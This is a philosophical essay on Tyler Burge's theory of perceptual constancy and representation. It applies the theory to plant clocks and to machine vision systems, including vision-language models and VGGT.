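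This content is nonconceptual because, in perception, attributing a property always serves to single something out. Thought can also attribute properties without using them to single anything out. In the thought that *that body is spherical*, "body" helps to single out a thing, but "spherical" only describes the thing already singled out. In the thought that *every planet is a body*, even "body" singles out nothing in particular. Burge says that an individual has concepts only if it can use them to attribute properties without singling anything out. His requirement resembles the idea that a concept must be usable apart from any present stimulus, but he states it in terms of the structure of thoughts.

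Burge also thinks that perception contains nothing equivalent to "if", "or" or "every", and probably nothing equivalent to "not". For example, a spider hunting prey may turn back from a route that does not lead to the prey. According to Burge, the spider had anticipated a continuous path and sees a gap. This mismatch can explain why it turns back, without any negation in what it sees.

In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) describes a level of the mind between perception and concepts, which includes the mental maps some animals use to find their way. These maps draw on perception but don't belong to any one sense, and they still have the structure of a phrase like "that F" rather than a sentence. In *Perception*, Burge (2022) develops a formal semantics for perceptual states and describes their format as iconic, or picture-like.

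### From sensory registration to perception

In Burge's view, many animals deal with their surroundings very well without representing them. A moth can fly towards a lamp by turning to whichever side receives more light. Salmon return from the ocean to their spawning grounds, often over thousands of miles, by following a series of chemical traces in the water. In such cases, an internal state covaries with stimulation in a way that benefits the animal. Burge calls this sensory registration. He sees no need to suppose that the moth represents a lamp at a certain place, because differences in stimulation between the two sides of its body are enough to explain its turning.

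Burge's most controversial example is path integration. An ant can leave its nest by a winding route and return in nearly a straight line. A mechanism inside the ant adds up information about its movements, and the running total corresponds to the direction and distance of the nest. In some animals, the mechanism's inputs are the energy spent on each step and the stress on the joints during turns. Burge argues that these inputs only register what is happening in the body, and that adding them up can't turn them into representations of space. He therefore denies that a useful match between internal states and the world is enough for content. But he accepts that the whole system represents space when an animal's path integration draws on perception.

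According to Burge, mere registration lacks perceptual constancy. As the camper walks from 20 m to 5 m away from a 1 m board, its visual angle grows from 2.9 to 11.4 degrees, but with size constancy she sees a board of unchanging size. Shape constancy lets her see a square table as square from different sides, and Adams and Maher describe a constancy for the volume of music as a listener walks towards or away from a speaker. Bats and dolphins locate things by sonar even though the echoes from different things at the same place vary greatly. Burge finds constancies in animals as simple as bees and spiders, which he thinks have no beliefs.

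He classifies individual capacities rather than whole senses. Tasting salt seems to involve no constancy, because what the tongue registers corresponds fairly directly to the salt in the food. But people can often tell where on the tongue a taste is, and this ability relies on constancies in their sense of their own bodies.

In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge calls perceptual constancies "certainly sufficient" for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the lecture, he explains that they are trivially sufficient, since a perceptual constancy is by definition a capacity to *represent* something as the same. Their necessity is mainly an empirical conjecture about the perceptual systems that exist now. He thinks that if a sensory capacity involves no constancy, scientists can explain it adequately without mentioning accuracy.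 He is also inclined to think, on more than empirical grounds, that a capacity which could not represent anything under varied stimulation would by its nature not be perceptual.

Because the sufficiency claim is trivial, we can't use it by itself to identify perceivers. Every sensory system ignores some variation in its input, if only by filtering out noise, and Burge accepts that many stable responses are not perceptual constancies. He says constancies differ from these other responses in the kind of processing involved, not its complexity. Perceptual processing has a structure that fits a particular environmental property, as the relation between angle, distance and width fits size. Other sensory processing tends to use general methods, such as weighting and averaging, that work in much the same way whatever the source of the stimulation.

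This description helps, but Burge does not offer it as a definition, and he declines to explain perceptual constancy in other terms. Adams, Maher and others argue that, once we set the definition aside, the mechanisms behind constancies are not enough for representation. Burge relies on a further test, which concerns how scientists explain the states in question.

### When accuracy helps to explain something

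Almost anything can be described as accurate or inaccurate. Someone could say that an organism's DNA represents its body more or less accurately, or that a planet's position represents its usual path round the sun. Burge thinks a state really has accuracy conditions only if they help explain it in a way nothing else can. He takes this to be a fact about the state itself, not about our attitude towards it.

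If someone puts a hot lamp beneath a thermostat in a cold room, a metal strip inside bends and the heating goes off. The strip's temperature explains why it bent, and the purpose for which people installed the thermostat explains why this counts as a failure. Adding that the thermostat misrepresented the room as warm explains nothing more. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge regards accuracy conditions for devices like this as trivial because "invoking them gains no empirical traction".

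Vision scientists, by contrast, try to explain when we see things accurately and when we have illusions. To explain the camper's mistake, they have to explain why the hanging board puts her in the same kind of state as a real 2 m board at 20 m. These two boards produce the same stimulation, but we can't group her states by stimulation alone, because a 2 m board at 5 m also puts her in a state that attributes the same size, even though its visual angle is about 22.6 degrees instead of 5.7. The states belong together because each is accurate only if the thing she sees is 2 m wide.

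Usefulness doesn't group them correctly either. Whether the board is 1 m or 2 m wide may not affect the camper's welfare, but her perception of the hanging board is still wrong. Burge argues more generally against reducing accuracy to usefulness, and Graham, in *The Function of Perception*, replies that accurate representation can itself be a biological function.

A sceptic could try to group the camper's states by their effects instead. Perhaps all the states we describe as attributing a width of 2 m lead to the same movements when she reaches for the board or walks round it. In his interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge answers that explanations of this kind are too unspecific to replace those that vision scientists give. He also says that a description of her brain alone would leave out how her brain states relate to her surroundings, which is what the science is about. These replies are strong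 against the reductions that philosophers have proposed so far, but they do not rule out every possible reduction, and Burge himself says that science is always open to one in principle. The result of his test therefore depends on how good the available explanations are.

### Why it is the animal that perceives

The processing that leads to the camper's perception of the board happens in parts of her. She doesn't carry it out and knows nothing about it. Burge still insists that the resulting state is *her* perception, and that vision science explains how individuals perceive as well as what happens inside them. This partly answers McDowell's "as if" reply. Burge agrees that perceptions belong to perceivers, but denies that this makes the content the science describes unreal.

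His reason is that perception serves the actions of the whole animal. Eating, mating, fleeing and finding its way require coordinated behaviour that its eyes or legs could not produce alone. Perception presents the animal with the goals, obstacles and threats that matter to these activities. When the camper walks round the board, the state that guides her is a state of the same individual who walks. The first registration of light on her retina, by contrast, is only a stage in producing that state.

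An individual's perception need not be conscious. Burge counts people with blindsight as perceivers because their responses show a range of constancies. He also cites evidence that some colour constancy in bumblebees arises in the retina, with hardly any processing and almost certainly before any consciousness could occur. If this is right, even a very simple mechanism can help make an animal a perceiver.

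An animal's activities help determine what it perceives, as Burge argued against Quine. What it represents also depends on what it can tell apart, and this discrimination has to be part of a perceptual constancy.

### What the account implies for machines

Most of Burge's conditions do not depend on what a perceiver is made of. The underdetermination problem is the same for a camera as for an eye, since a 1 m board at 10 m and a 2 m board at 20 m appear the same size in a photograph. On his view, perception does not require concepts or consciousness, so lacking either would not disqualify a machine.

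Burge also describes the changes within visual systems as computational. He says computers can model theories of perception, and he credits computer simulations with helping to turn the study of vision into a rigorous science from the 1970s. None of this implies that a computer running such a model perceives. On his view, what a state represents depends on the perceiver's relations to an environment as well as on the computation. This is his anti-individualism, the thesis that most mental states are what they are partly because of such relations. The same calculation could therefore represent the width of boards in one system and nothing in another.

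In the interview, he says that the causal relations that matter can lie in an individual's learning history or in the evolution of the systems it inherits. A network has no such evolutionary history, but its training might count as a learning history. The photographs in its training set came from real scenes, so a causal path runs from things in the world to its weights. It is less clear whether a path through other people's photographs is of the right sort, especially for a network that never receives light from its own surroundings.

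The most serious obstacle is biological function. Adams and Maher read *Origins of Objectivity* as requiring every genuine perceptual state to have an evolved biological function of indicating something in the environment. If that is Burge's view, no present machine perceives, however good its constancies are. The lecture that Barcellos translated offers some evidence against this reading. In it, Burge says that information registration applies as literally to a water pump's sensitivity to liquid levels as to perceptual states, and that one *can* add biological function to the notion. He also says that registration is neither sufficient nor necessary for representation. But these remarks are about registration and representation in general, so Burge could still require biological function for perception.

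Even if Burge accepts the requirement, his argument about constancies does not support it. Each step in the size example would also apply to a manufactured system estimating the board's width, and its estimate could be wrong for the same reason. He also says that the function of a perceptual state is to represent accurately rather than to achieve a practical result. Anyone who restricts perception to living things would have to explain why a state can have that function only if evolution first gave it a practical one.

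The link with whole animals is a different kind of restriction, because it favours some machines over others. A robot that steers round obstacles is navigating, which is on Burge's list of basic activities. We can explain its movements partly by the positions of walls and furniture, which gives some reason to think its states are about those things and not about pixels. An image classifier that only outputs labels has no such activities, so nothing it does favours the hypothesis that it represents boards over the hypothesis that it represents patterns in photographs.

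The label a system outputs is also a poor guide to its perceptual content. Burge holds that the human visual system by itself attributes shapes, colours, motions and perhaps features such as danger, but not the property of being a car, which enters our psychology through language. Similarly, a classifier that outputs "car" might have states that represent a shape and a colour but none that represents a car as a car.

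A machine that failed all of these conditions might still have some kind of content, because they are conditions on perception, which Burge considers the most primitive kind of representation but not the only one. He says that the content of concepts we express in language depends partly on our relations to other people, on whom we rely for a connection to the world. But humans who have these relations can already perceive, and Burge does not claim that the relations could determine content without perception.

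For vision systems, the explanatory test matters most. Suppose engineers find that part of a network responds in the same way to a board 1 m wide at distances of 5, 10 and 20 m. This shows that the response is stable, but Burge accepts that many stable responses represent nothing. To count the response as a perceptual constancy, the engineers would need to show that the best explanation of it has to refer to the board's width and the possibility of misrepresenting that width.

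## Are perceptual constancies enough for representation?

Burge wants his account of perception to include bees and spiders but exclude plants. If plants also have the mechanisms behind perceptual constancies, he must accept either that plants represent the world or that these mechanisms are not enough for representation. This matters for machines because an engineer could easily build one that meets a criterion plants can meet.

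Burge's definition of perceptual constancy can't settle whether constancies are enough for representation, because it already mentions representation. Cohen's *Perceptual Constancy* gives the textbook definition, a stable perceptual response under varying conditions. This definition leaves open whether the response has any content.

### Clocks in plants

A plant bending towards a window is a weak test case for representation. Maher's *Representing Plants* (2017) describes the light's first effects on the plant's light-sensitive cells as arguably a sign of the sun. But we can explain the bending without treating those effects as a sign, because the shaded side of the stem grows faster and tips the stem towards the light.

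Circadian clocks are harder to dismiss. Morgan (2018), in *Mindless accuracy*, argues that all sorts of mindless systems have states with their own accuracy conditions, and these clocks are his main example. A circadian clock is a network of chemical reactions inside a cell that cycles roughly every 24 hours, even without outside cues. The flowering plant *Lavatera* uses its clock to turn its leaves overnight towards where the sun will rise. Thale cress uses its clock to prepare a chemical defence for the time of day when insects are most likely to attack.

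Light and temperature keep a plant's clock in step with the day, but neither is enough to determine the time of day. The same dim light can reach a leaf at dawn, at dusk or under heavy cloud at noon, so its effect depends on the clock's stage. Light delays the cycle early in the clock's night and advances it late in the night. The clock also compensates for temperature. A rise of 10 °C makes many chemical reactions run two or three times as fast, which would shorten a 24-hour cycle to between 8 and 12 hours, but the cycle's length changes little over the temperatures a plant normally meets.

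This resembles how the camper's visual system estimates the width of a board. In both cases, the stimulation is consistent with several states of the world, and a built-in bias suited to the normal environment favours one of them. The clock's bias is its own rhythm, which roughly matches the Earth's rotation. Both systems can also go wrong in unusual conditions. Biologists study what happens when the clock no longer matches the day outside by putting plants under artificial days or altering the genes behind the clock.

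In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge says that sensitivity to the time of day can come purely from rhythms in an organism's body. That answer would work for a clock that ran without outside cues, but it ignores how the clock uses ambiguous cues to stay synchronized with the day. In 2014 he added that no science treats a plant's internal states as having accuracy conditions. Morgan replies by quoting biologists who write about the accuracy of plant clocks and say that an accurate clock increases photosynthesis. These quotations are weaker evidence than he suggests, since a biologist may call a clock accurate only because it keeps a regular period.

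Burge could also say that a plant's clock is only useful or harmful, not accurate or inaccurate. Morgan imagines an insect that evolves to attack later in the day, when the plant's defence normally runs low. The clock would still be accurate, but its accuracy would harm the plant. He contrasts plants with a Somalian cavefish that has lived in darkness for about two million years. Its clock has a period of about 47 hours and still regulates its metabolism, but no longer coordinates the fish with day and night. Calling the fish's clock inaccurate would explain nothing about the fish, whereas the match between the clock of thale cress and the time of day explains how the plant avoids being eaten.

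Burge's best remaining reply is that the match fully explains the clock case, and that calling it "accuracy" adds nothing. But a sceptic could say the same about the match between the camper's visual state and the board. Burge would have to show that explanations in vision science need the notion of accuracy and explanations of clocks do not. The usefulness of constancy mechanisms does not show this.

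Morgan argues against the view that any state with content of its own is a mental state. He does not conclude that plants lack content. If he is right, a plant can have accurate and inaccurate states without having a mind.

### Distal causes and appearances

Adams and Maher draw nearly the opposite lesson. They think constancy mechanisms by themselves have no more content than the sensory responses Burge excludes from representation.

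Adams and Maher give the example of shivering, which has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has dropped. Shivering can occur when the temperature is normal, so it can indicate wrongly, as a constancy mechanism can. The remaining difference is that shivering indicates a condition of the body, while a shape constancy indicates the shape of something outside it. Adams and Maher ask why this difference should give a shape constancy accuracy conditions if shivering has none.

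They reconstruct Burge's answer as an argument. A mechanism with the function of indicating distal things can distinguish what depends on the perceiver from what does not. Making this distinction is like distinguishing appearance from reality, and anything that can do that has accuracy conditions. They reject the comparison with appearance and reality. The pattern of light on the camper's retina is as real as the board, so a mechanism that separates the two is distinguishing one real thing from another. The pattern also cannot be an appearance, because an appearance presents the world as being some way, and Burge agrees that the retinal pattern represents nothing.

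The objection succeeds against that argument, but Burge doesn't have to rely on it. He can say that constancies matter because explaining them requires accuracy conditions, whereas the effects of a drop in temperature are enough to explain shivering. On this reply, distance from the body is only a sign of that difference. The reply depends on his explanatory test, which the case of plant clocks has already given some reason to doubt.

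Adams and Maher also doubt that variation in the stimulation matters. A sphere has the same outline from every side, yet we don't think people represent the shapes of cubes but not of spheres. This example is less troubling for Burge, because the sphere's image still changes with distance and lighting, and a perceiver can have the capacity to cope with variation even when nothing varies.

### Under-constancy and self-correction

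In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported cells in the frog's retina that respond strongly to small, dark, moving spots. Scientists nicknamed them "bug detectors" and thought they almost entirely controlled feeding. In later experiments by David Ingle and others, frogs usually ignored a large, distant object even if its image on the retina was as small as a nearby insect's, but they snapped at small objects close enough to cast a large image. The philosopher Peter Schulte concludes that frogs respond to the real size of objects rather than the size of the retinal stimulus.

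Adams and Maher object that size constancy is usually imperfect. In under-constancy, perceived size falls between the real size and the size expected from the retinal image alone. If someone moves a board 1 m wide from 10 m to 20 m away, its visual angle halves. With full constancy it still looks 1 m wide, and with no constancy it looks 50 cm wide. If it looks 90 cm wide, the degree of constancy is (90 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.8.

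Experiments on people often find such compromises. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, describes a 1902 experiment in which Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange black cords on a white table so that the cords looked parallel. They set the cords to spread apart with distance, although someone with full constancy would have laid them parallel. Instructions also affect the results. People asked how large a thing looks tend to show under-constancy or full constancy, while people asked how large it really is tend to show full constancy or overestimate its size. Carl Granrud found that between the ages of five and ten, children learn to reason about the effects of distance. He suggests that size constancy at long distances comes from judgement rather than perception.

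Adams and Maher accept that a representation can be wrong, but they object that a constancy mechanism can't do anything about its failures. They distinguish two ways of being subject to a norm. A system is *originally beholden* to a norm if it can change its own behaviour in response to its failures to meet that norm, as someone can when he tells himself to shut his mouth. It is only *derivatively beholden* if something else has to make the change, as when someone says that a window should be shut and somebody has to shut it.

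Following John Haugeland, they distinguish original from derived content and argue that original content requires original beholdenness to a norm of accuracy. The mechanism that makes the distant board look too small can't correct itself, so on its own it has at most derived content. To meet the requirement, a system only has to be able to respond to errors. It doesn't have to notice every error or correct any particular one.

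Burge can reply that he attributes perception to the whole animal. The camper can walk up to the board and see how wide it is. Adams and Maher would welcome this, since they think constancy mechanisms can help produce genuine representations as parts of larger systems. They suggest that vervet monkeys may belong to such a system. Vervets give different alarm calls for different predators, and some disputed evidence suggests that adults punish infants for false alarms and reward correct ones.

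The disagreement then concerns animals that can't correct their errors. It is unclear why their states couldn't be inaccurate. To correct an error, a system has to detect it, usually by comparing one state with another that is closer to the truth. If the second state also needs a correctable history before it can be accurate, we need to explain how the process starts. Adams and Maher could answer that the states acquire content together, as parts of one self-correcting system, but they would need an argument for this, and under-constancy doesn't provide one.

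### Constancy without guesswork

Burge thinks the visual system must go beyond its stimulation to achieve constancy. Some psychologists, notably James Gibson, have argued that the stimulation contains more information than Burge's view suggests. If a pattern in the light stays the same while everything else varies, a stable response to that pattern might be mere sensory registration.

Suppose a sheet of paper that reflects 80 per cent of the light falling on it lies next to one that reflects 20 per cent. Under a light of strength 100 they reflect 80 and 20 units, and under a light of strength 50 they reflect 40 and 10. The amounts change, but the ratio is 4 to 1 both times. In 1994, David Foster and Sérgio Nascimento showed that ratios of activity in the colour-sensitive cells of the retina could in principle support constancy for the relations between colours.

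This ratio doesn't determine the shade of either sheet, because papers reflecting 20 and 5 per cent also have a ratio of 4 to 1. People see particular shades of grey, so something else must determine which ones. *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, by Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, describes Alan Gilchrist's theory that the visual system treats the brightest surface as white. When nothing in view is white, this rule produces an illusion. Burge could call the rule a formation principle. He could add that the ratio is a reliable guide only under even lighting, since halving the light on the lighter sheet changes the ratio to 2 to 1. The objection is therefore strongest where an invariant completely specifies a property in the perceiver's normal environment, and researchers have to look for such invariants case by case.

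Ganson and colleagues give an example of constancy that seems to need no guesswork. A fruit fly turns to follow movements of the scene around it. When it turns 10 degrees to the left, its image of the scene shifts 10 degrees to the right, as if the scene had moved. Without a way to tell these cases apart, each turn would trigger another in the opposite direction. But if the fly's visual system receives a signal about the fly's own movements, it can subtract their effect without having to favour one possible scene over others.

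Burge describes similar cases as computation without representation. Ganson and colleagues find this ad hoc, because psychologists treat such direction constancy as a genuine constancy. They also point out that people can judge distance from the angle between their eyes' lines of sight. This angle and the separation between the eyes determine the distance. For eyes 6.4 cm apart looking straight ahead, the angle is about 3.7 degrees at 1 m and 1.8 degrees at 2 m. Burge counts judging distance this way as perception and says that the stimulation still leaves open whether there is any object at that distance. That is true, but it doesn't make the distance itself uncertain. The need to overcome ambiguous stimulation therefore seems a poor way to distinguish perceiving from merely registering.

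### Accuracy or guidance for action

Accuracy may not be the purpose of perception, even if vision scientists routinely describe constancies as accurate. Springle argues that the success of David Marr's approach can't show that accuracy is the purpose, because the approach assumes from the start that vision should describe the world correctly. A rival approach, active vision, starts from the actions that vision guides. For example, engineers have built surveillance systems that turn a camera to follow a suspect without identifying what they are following.

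She also draws on Kathleen Akins's study of our sense of temperature. The same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, which would be a fault in a thermometer. Akins calls such senses "narcissistic" because they respond to how the stimulus affects the body. Burge can agree, since he himself excludes many sensory capacities from representation. But Hatfield, in *On Perceptual Constancy*, holds that even the constancies do not aim at full accuracy. If he is right, under-constancy in vision need not be a failure.

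In his interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge answers that a perceptual state's function is "to get something right, not to get something done". A state that guides action can still have this function. The surveillance system may not identify the suspect, but it has to keep track of where he is, and an error about his location would explain why it lost him. Active vision therefore gives a reason to attribute less content to the system, but doesn't by itself justify attributing none.

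The frog is a better case for Springle. She uses a survey by Karen Neander, who reports that scientists who study frogs' brains and behaviour seldom speak of error about what a state represents, though they do ask whether a response is appropriate. Springle proposes that perceptual states work as instructions to the animal instead of descriptions. A frog's state might amount to "snap there", which is appropriate if snapping there would meet the frog's need. Such a state could be inappropriate, but it wouldn't have accuracy conditions.

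### Simple content or a further condition

One option is to accept that plants and other very simple systems have content, which would not give them minds.

Anyone who wants to exclude plants has to add a condition beyond perceptual constancy. Adams and Maher would add the ability to respond to one's own errors. Ganson and colleagues find Fred Dretske's emphasis on learning more promising. A rat that has learned that white walls in a maze lead to food will follow them, and would stop if they no longer led there. So what its visual state indicates helps explain its behaviour. An instinctive response would continue even if the state came to indicate something else, so the state's content would not explain the response, however good the animal's constancies were. Burge objects that our best theories of learning already presuppose a learner that can represent things. The condition also denies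 explanatory content to animals acting purely on instinct, including some that Burge counts as perceivers.

Matthen, in *PLANTS SENSE. BUT ONLY ANIMALS PERCEIVE*, proposes that a perceiver must sense things as distinct from itself. Someone who hears a squeal outside the window, for example, hears it as coming from a place in a space that also contains her own body. He argues that plants never do this, although their sensing can be complex. A pea tendril rubbed in the dark stays uncoiled, for instance, but coils if light reaches it within about two hours. His condition separates animals from plants without requiring learning. It is plausible as a condition on perception but less plausible as one on representation, because a plant's internal clock could be wrong about the time of day without presenting the time as something distinct from the plant.

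Constancies may instead help settle what a state is about, once something else has given it content. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar discusses Schulte's attempt to use them this way. Schulte adds constancies to Neander's theory, which bases content on function, to explain why vision represents the colours and shapes of objects rather than the light that reaches the eye. On that approach, a biological function makes error possible, and a constancy helps determine what the error is about. A plant's clock might still count as representing, since it has the function of keeping time.

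Accepting simple content has the fewest drawbacks of these options. Requiring learning and self-correction may exclude animals as well as plants, and Matthen's requirement concerns perception more than accuracy. If we accept simple content, a machine could have content without a mind or even a perceiver's point of view. But, as with the clock, a stable response would count as representation only if its match or mismatch with something in the world explained how the machine succeeds or fails.

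## Do machine vision systems have perceptual constancies?

An image classifier may output "board" whether a board is near or far. This isn't size constancy, because the label is the same for boards of every width. Size constancy would require something inside the network to respond to a board's actual width at any distance. It would then respond differently to a narrow board nearby and a wide board farther away, even if both took up the same amount of the picture.

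Later stages of the network would have to use this response. Researchers often look for information in a network by training a probe, a small model that reads a given property off the activations. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. A causal intervention is a better test of use. For example, researchers could set the activations to the values they normally have for a 2 m board, then check whether the network's later outputs change as they would for a real 2 m board.

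A misleading cue should also cause a particular error. The network should respond to the 1 m board hanging from wires as it does to 2 m boards at any distance, not just to the one 2 m board that gives the same picture. A response that only tracked some pattern in the picture would be unlikely to be the same for such different pictures.

### Transforming away unwanted variation

Convolutional networks, which led image recognition for much of the 2010s, get some of their stability from two repeated steps. In the first, a small detector, such as one for vertical edges, scans the whole picture and outputs a number for each place. In the second, a pooling unit passes on the highest of several neighbouring numbers. If the detector gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 at three neighbouring places, the unit passes on 0.9. If the edge then shifts slightly and the numbers become 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the unit still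 passes on 0.9. Over many layers, the network comes to tolerate larger changes in more complex features.

Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic*, calls this process transformational abstraction. Its purpose is to remove "nuisance variation", such as differences in size, position and rotation that make pictures of the same kind of thing look different. At first, a cat seen from the front is more like a dog seen from the front than like a cat seen from behind. Each layer changes which pictures count as similar, until the cats are close together and apart from the dogs. Buckner borrows a comparison from the neuroscientist James DiCarlo and his colleagues, in which the categories start like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball and the layers gradually unfold them.

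Buckner uses this to defend John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle is of no particular sort of triangle, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed the passage because nobody can picture a triangle with inconsistent properties. Buckner replies that the general idea could be a region of the transformed space rather than a picture, with each particular triangle at its own point within it.

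A system that groups cats together tolerates changes in pose, but does not yet have constancy for any property of a cat. Pooling also works the same way on every feature it receives, so it resembles the general-purpose processing that Burge contrasts with perception. But Buckner adds that a system could keep track of where each picture falls within its region and run the transformations in reverse to recover the original pose and size. Such a system would separate facts about the object from facts about the viewpoint and keep both, which is close to what Burge means by objectification.

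### Texture, local features and shape

Tolerance of pose also doesn't show which features a network relies on. ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories, and in 2017, the last year of an annual contest to classify them, 29 of the 38 teams scored above 95 per cent. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues warn that such scores don't show how a network recognises things. Cats differ from cars in shape, texture, colour and usual background, and a network could do well by relying on any of these. Networks also predict people's mistakes and brain activity, but this doesn't settle the matter, since a digital clock predicts what a mechanical clock will show even though the two work differently.

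Experiments that vary one feature at a time, such as those described in *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026), are more informative. A line drawing keeps an object's shape but removes most of its texture. People recognise such drawings at first sight, but networks trained on photographs did poorly until researchers also trained them on drawings. In another experiment, researchers flipped the top part of each object in drawings and silhouettes from left to right, which disrupts the overall shape but keeps most local detail. This made people much worse at recognising the objects but hardly changed the networks' performance, so the networks were apparently relying on local features.

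A network that relies on texture can still be representing the world, because the coarseness of a cat's fur is a property of the cat, as its shape is. The network could have a constancy for coarseness if it responded in the same way to the same fur near and far, even though each hair takes up more of the picture when the cat is close. Reliance on some other features is harder to defend. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that vision transformers, a newer type of network, often rely on backgrounds and even watermarks. A network that relies on a watermark is responding to a feature of the photograph and not to anything in the scene.

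More accurate networks still differ from human vision in these ways. Linsley and colleagues compared networks with recordings from neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. The match improved until the networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse as accuracy rose further. They also asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. This match also improved with accuracy at first, then declined.

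But what the networks rely on depends on their training. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked, the networks also matched the monkeys' neurons better. Newer designs still have the problem. Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks, including transformers, on altered pictures that require the viewer to extract an object's shape. People score over 90 per cent on these, and no network came near that.

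The results show that recognising an object in many photographs is poor evidence of shape constancy. Neither team asked whether the networks have representational content, and a network doesn't have to resemble a primate to represent something. Burge counts bees as perceivers, though they presumably see the world very differently from us.

### What vision-language models answer

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and reply in text, so researchers can ask them about the size, colour or shape of things. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models this way in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*. They describe a dataset of 253 experiments but say their results come from 236. Most of the experiments use photographs or videos, 25 use material from classic psychology experiments, and five use AI-generated pictures of simple solids.

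With outliers excluded, the models averaged 72 per cent accuracy for shape, 59 per cent for colour and 58 per cent for size. Individual models ranged from below 20 per cent to above 90 per cent. Larger models tended to score higher, by about 13 percentage points on size and about 10 points on colour and shape for a tenfold increase in weights. The highest scorers included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old, so the averages are weak evidence of how current models would do.

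A more lasting limitation is that the test scores only the models' answers. A model may answer "white" for a wall in shadow because it has discounted the shadow, or because it has learned from text and photographs that such walls are usually white. Similarly, it can answer "round" for a plate without inferring the shape from the ellipse in the picture. One could separate these explanations by photographing a white wall in shade and a grey wall in bright light, so that both produce the same pixel values, and asking the model what colour each wall is.

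Sun and colleagues recognise the difficulty and ask whether the models have "functional constancy", real stability under physical changes, or only "correlational constancy", a by-product of exposure to many similar examples. They also suspect that shape was the easiest property because the models could use simple geometric shortcuts. If so, a high score on shape could reflect the same kind of shortcut as recognising cats by their fur.

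### Mistaking height in the picture for distance

Vision-language models sometimes judge distance by height in the picture, as the camper did with the hanging board. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted questions about which of two objects is further away by whether the further object was also higher in the picture. On one standard test, EmbSpatial-Bench, the further object was higher in 976 cases and lower in 129, with another 101 too close to classify. A rule that always chose the higher object would be right in 88 per cent of the clear cases.

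Every model did worse when the further object was lower. Alibaba's large model Qwen3-VL-235B scored 73.3 per cent when height was a good guide to distance and 41.7 per cent when it was misleading. Extra training on spatial questions did not reliably help. The gap for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, grew from 22 to 37 percentage points after training on two million more examples.

Photographs contain many cues at once, so Min and colleagues also built artificial scenes in which height is no guide to distance. They placed two objects on the inside surface of a tunnel, at fixed distances from the camera, and moved each one through 16 positions around the tunnel's floor, walls and ceiling. They scored each model by the average probability it gave to the right answer when choosing between "yes" and "no". Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.78 when the further object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower. Qwen3-VL-235B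 scored 0.95 and 0.88.

A model that responded only to height would be wrong in the misleading cases as often as it was right in the others. The smaller model roughly fits this pattern. The larger one doesn't, so something besides height must determine most of its answers. It may be using another cue in the picture, since objects further down a tunnel appear nearer the centre. That would not count against it, because every visual system depends on such cues. The important question is whether the cues all feed a single internal state that corresponds to distance.

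Min and colleagues looked for such a state. They asked a model the same question twice with the objects in the opposite order, so that the right answer changed from "far" to "close", and recorded how one layer's activations changed. If the model represents distance consistently, this change should point in much the same direction for every picture. In all the models for which they report these measurements, the directions agreed less across pictures for distance than for left and right or above and below.

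They also measured how much each model's internal representations of "higher" and "further" overlapped. Writing *a*, *b*, *f* and *c* for the average changes for above, below, far and close, the index is ¼[cos(*a*, *f*) + cos(*b*, *c*) − cos(*a*, *c*) − cos(*b*, *f*)]. It is 0 if height and distance are independent and 1 if the model represents them as the same thing. NVILA-Lite-2B scored 0.55 after training on two million spatial examples, and was right in 41 per cent of the misleading cases on EmbSpatial-Bench. RoboRefer, which has the same basic design but was trained on over 20 million examples, some with depth measurements, scored 0.36 and was right in 60 per cent.

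This is better evidence than answers alone. The models err systematically when a normally reliable cue is misleading, and their errors correlate with a measurable feature of their internal states. Models with a more consistent direction for distance in the tunnel pictures also tended to do better on misleading photographs. But these are correlations, and Min and colleagues don't report changing the activations to see whether the answers would change. They also measured the activations after the model had read a question, so the activations may partly reflect the answer it was about to give rather than how it had processed the picture.

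### Matching an object across viewpoints

The strongest evidence for a constancy comes from VGGT, a network released in 2025 that had a different kind of training. It learns from sets of pictures of one scene taken from different places, and has to predict where each camera was and how far away the surface shown at each pixel is. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested it on a task they also gave to more than 300 people. Each trial had three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, which had to be picked out. Some of the objects were familiar, such as chairs, and others were abstract shapes without names.

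Bonnen and colleagues gave VGGT no training on this task. They used the confidence values it outputs with its depth estimates. Apart from a smoothness term, its training loss for a pixel is *ce* − α log *c*, where *e* is the error in the estimated depth, *c* is the network's confidence and α is a constant. This loss is lowest when *c* = α/*e*, so training pushes the network to halve its confidence where its error is likely to be twice as large. Confidence should be high when two pictures show the same surfaces, because each picture then helps the network estimate depth in the other. The researchers gave VGGT the pictures in pairs and counted the picture with the lowest confidence as its choice.

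On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, an image model trained on single pictures, scored 28.5. The comparison isn't exact, because Bonnen and colleagues had to use a different measure for DINOv2, the similarity between its activations for each picture. But VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage and gets all its information about the pictures through it. DINOv2's activations must therefore contain enough information to match the objects, even though similar objects do not produce similar activations. So a model can have this information without responding to shape in a stable way.

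People did worse on trials where VGGT was less confident. They were right 63 per cent of the time where its confidence was lowest and 92.5 per cent where it was highest. They also took longer on trials that VGGT could solve only in its later layers. As Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge, this may be because some trials are hard for any system, even if people and VGGT solve them differently.

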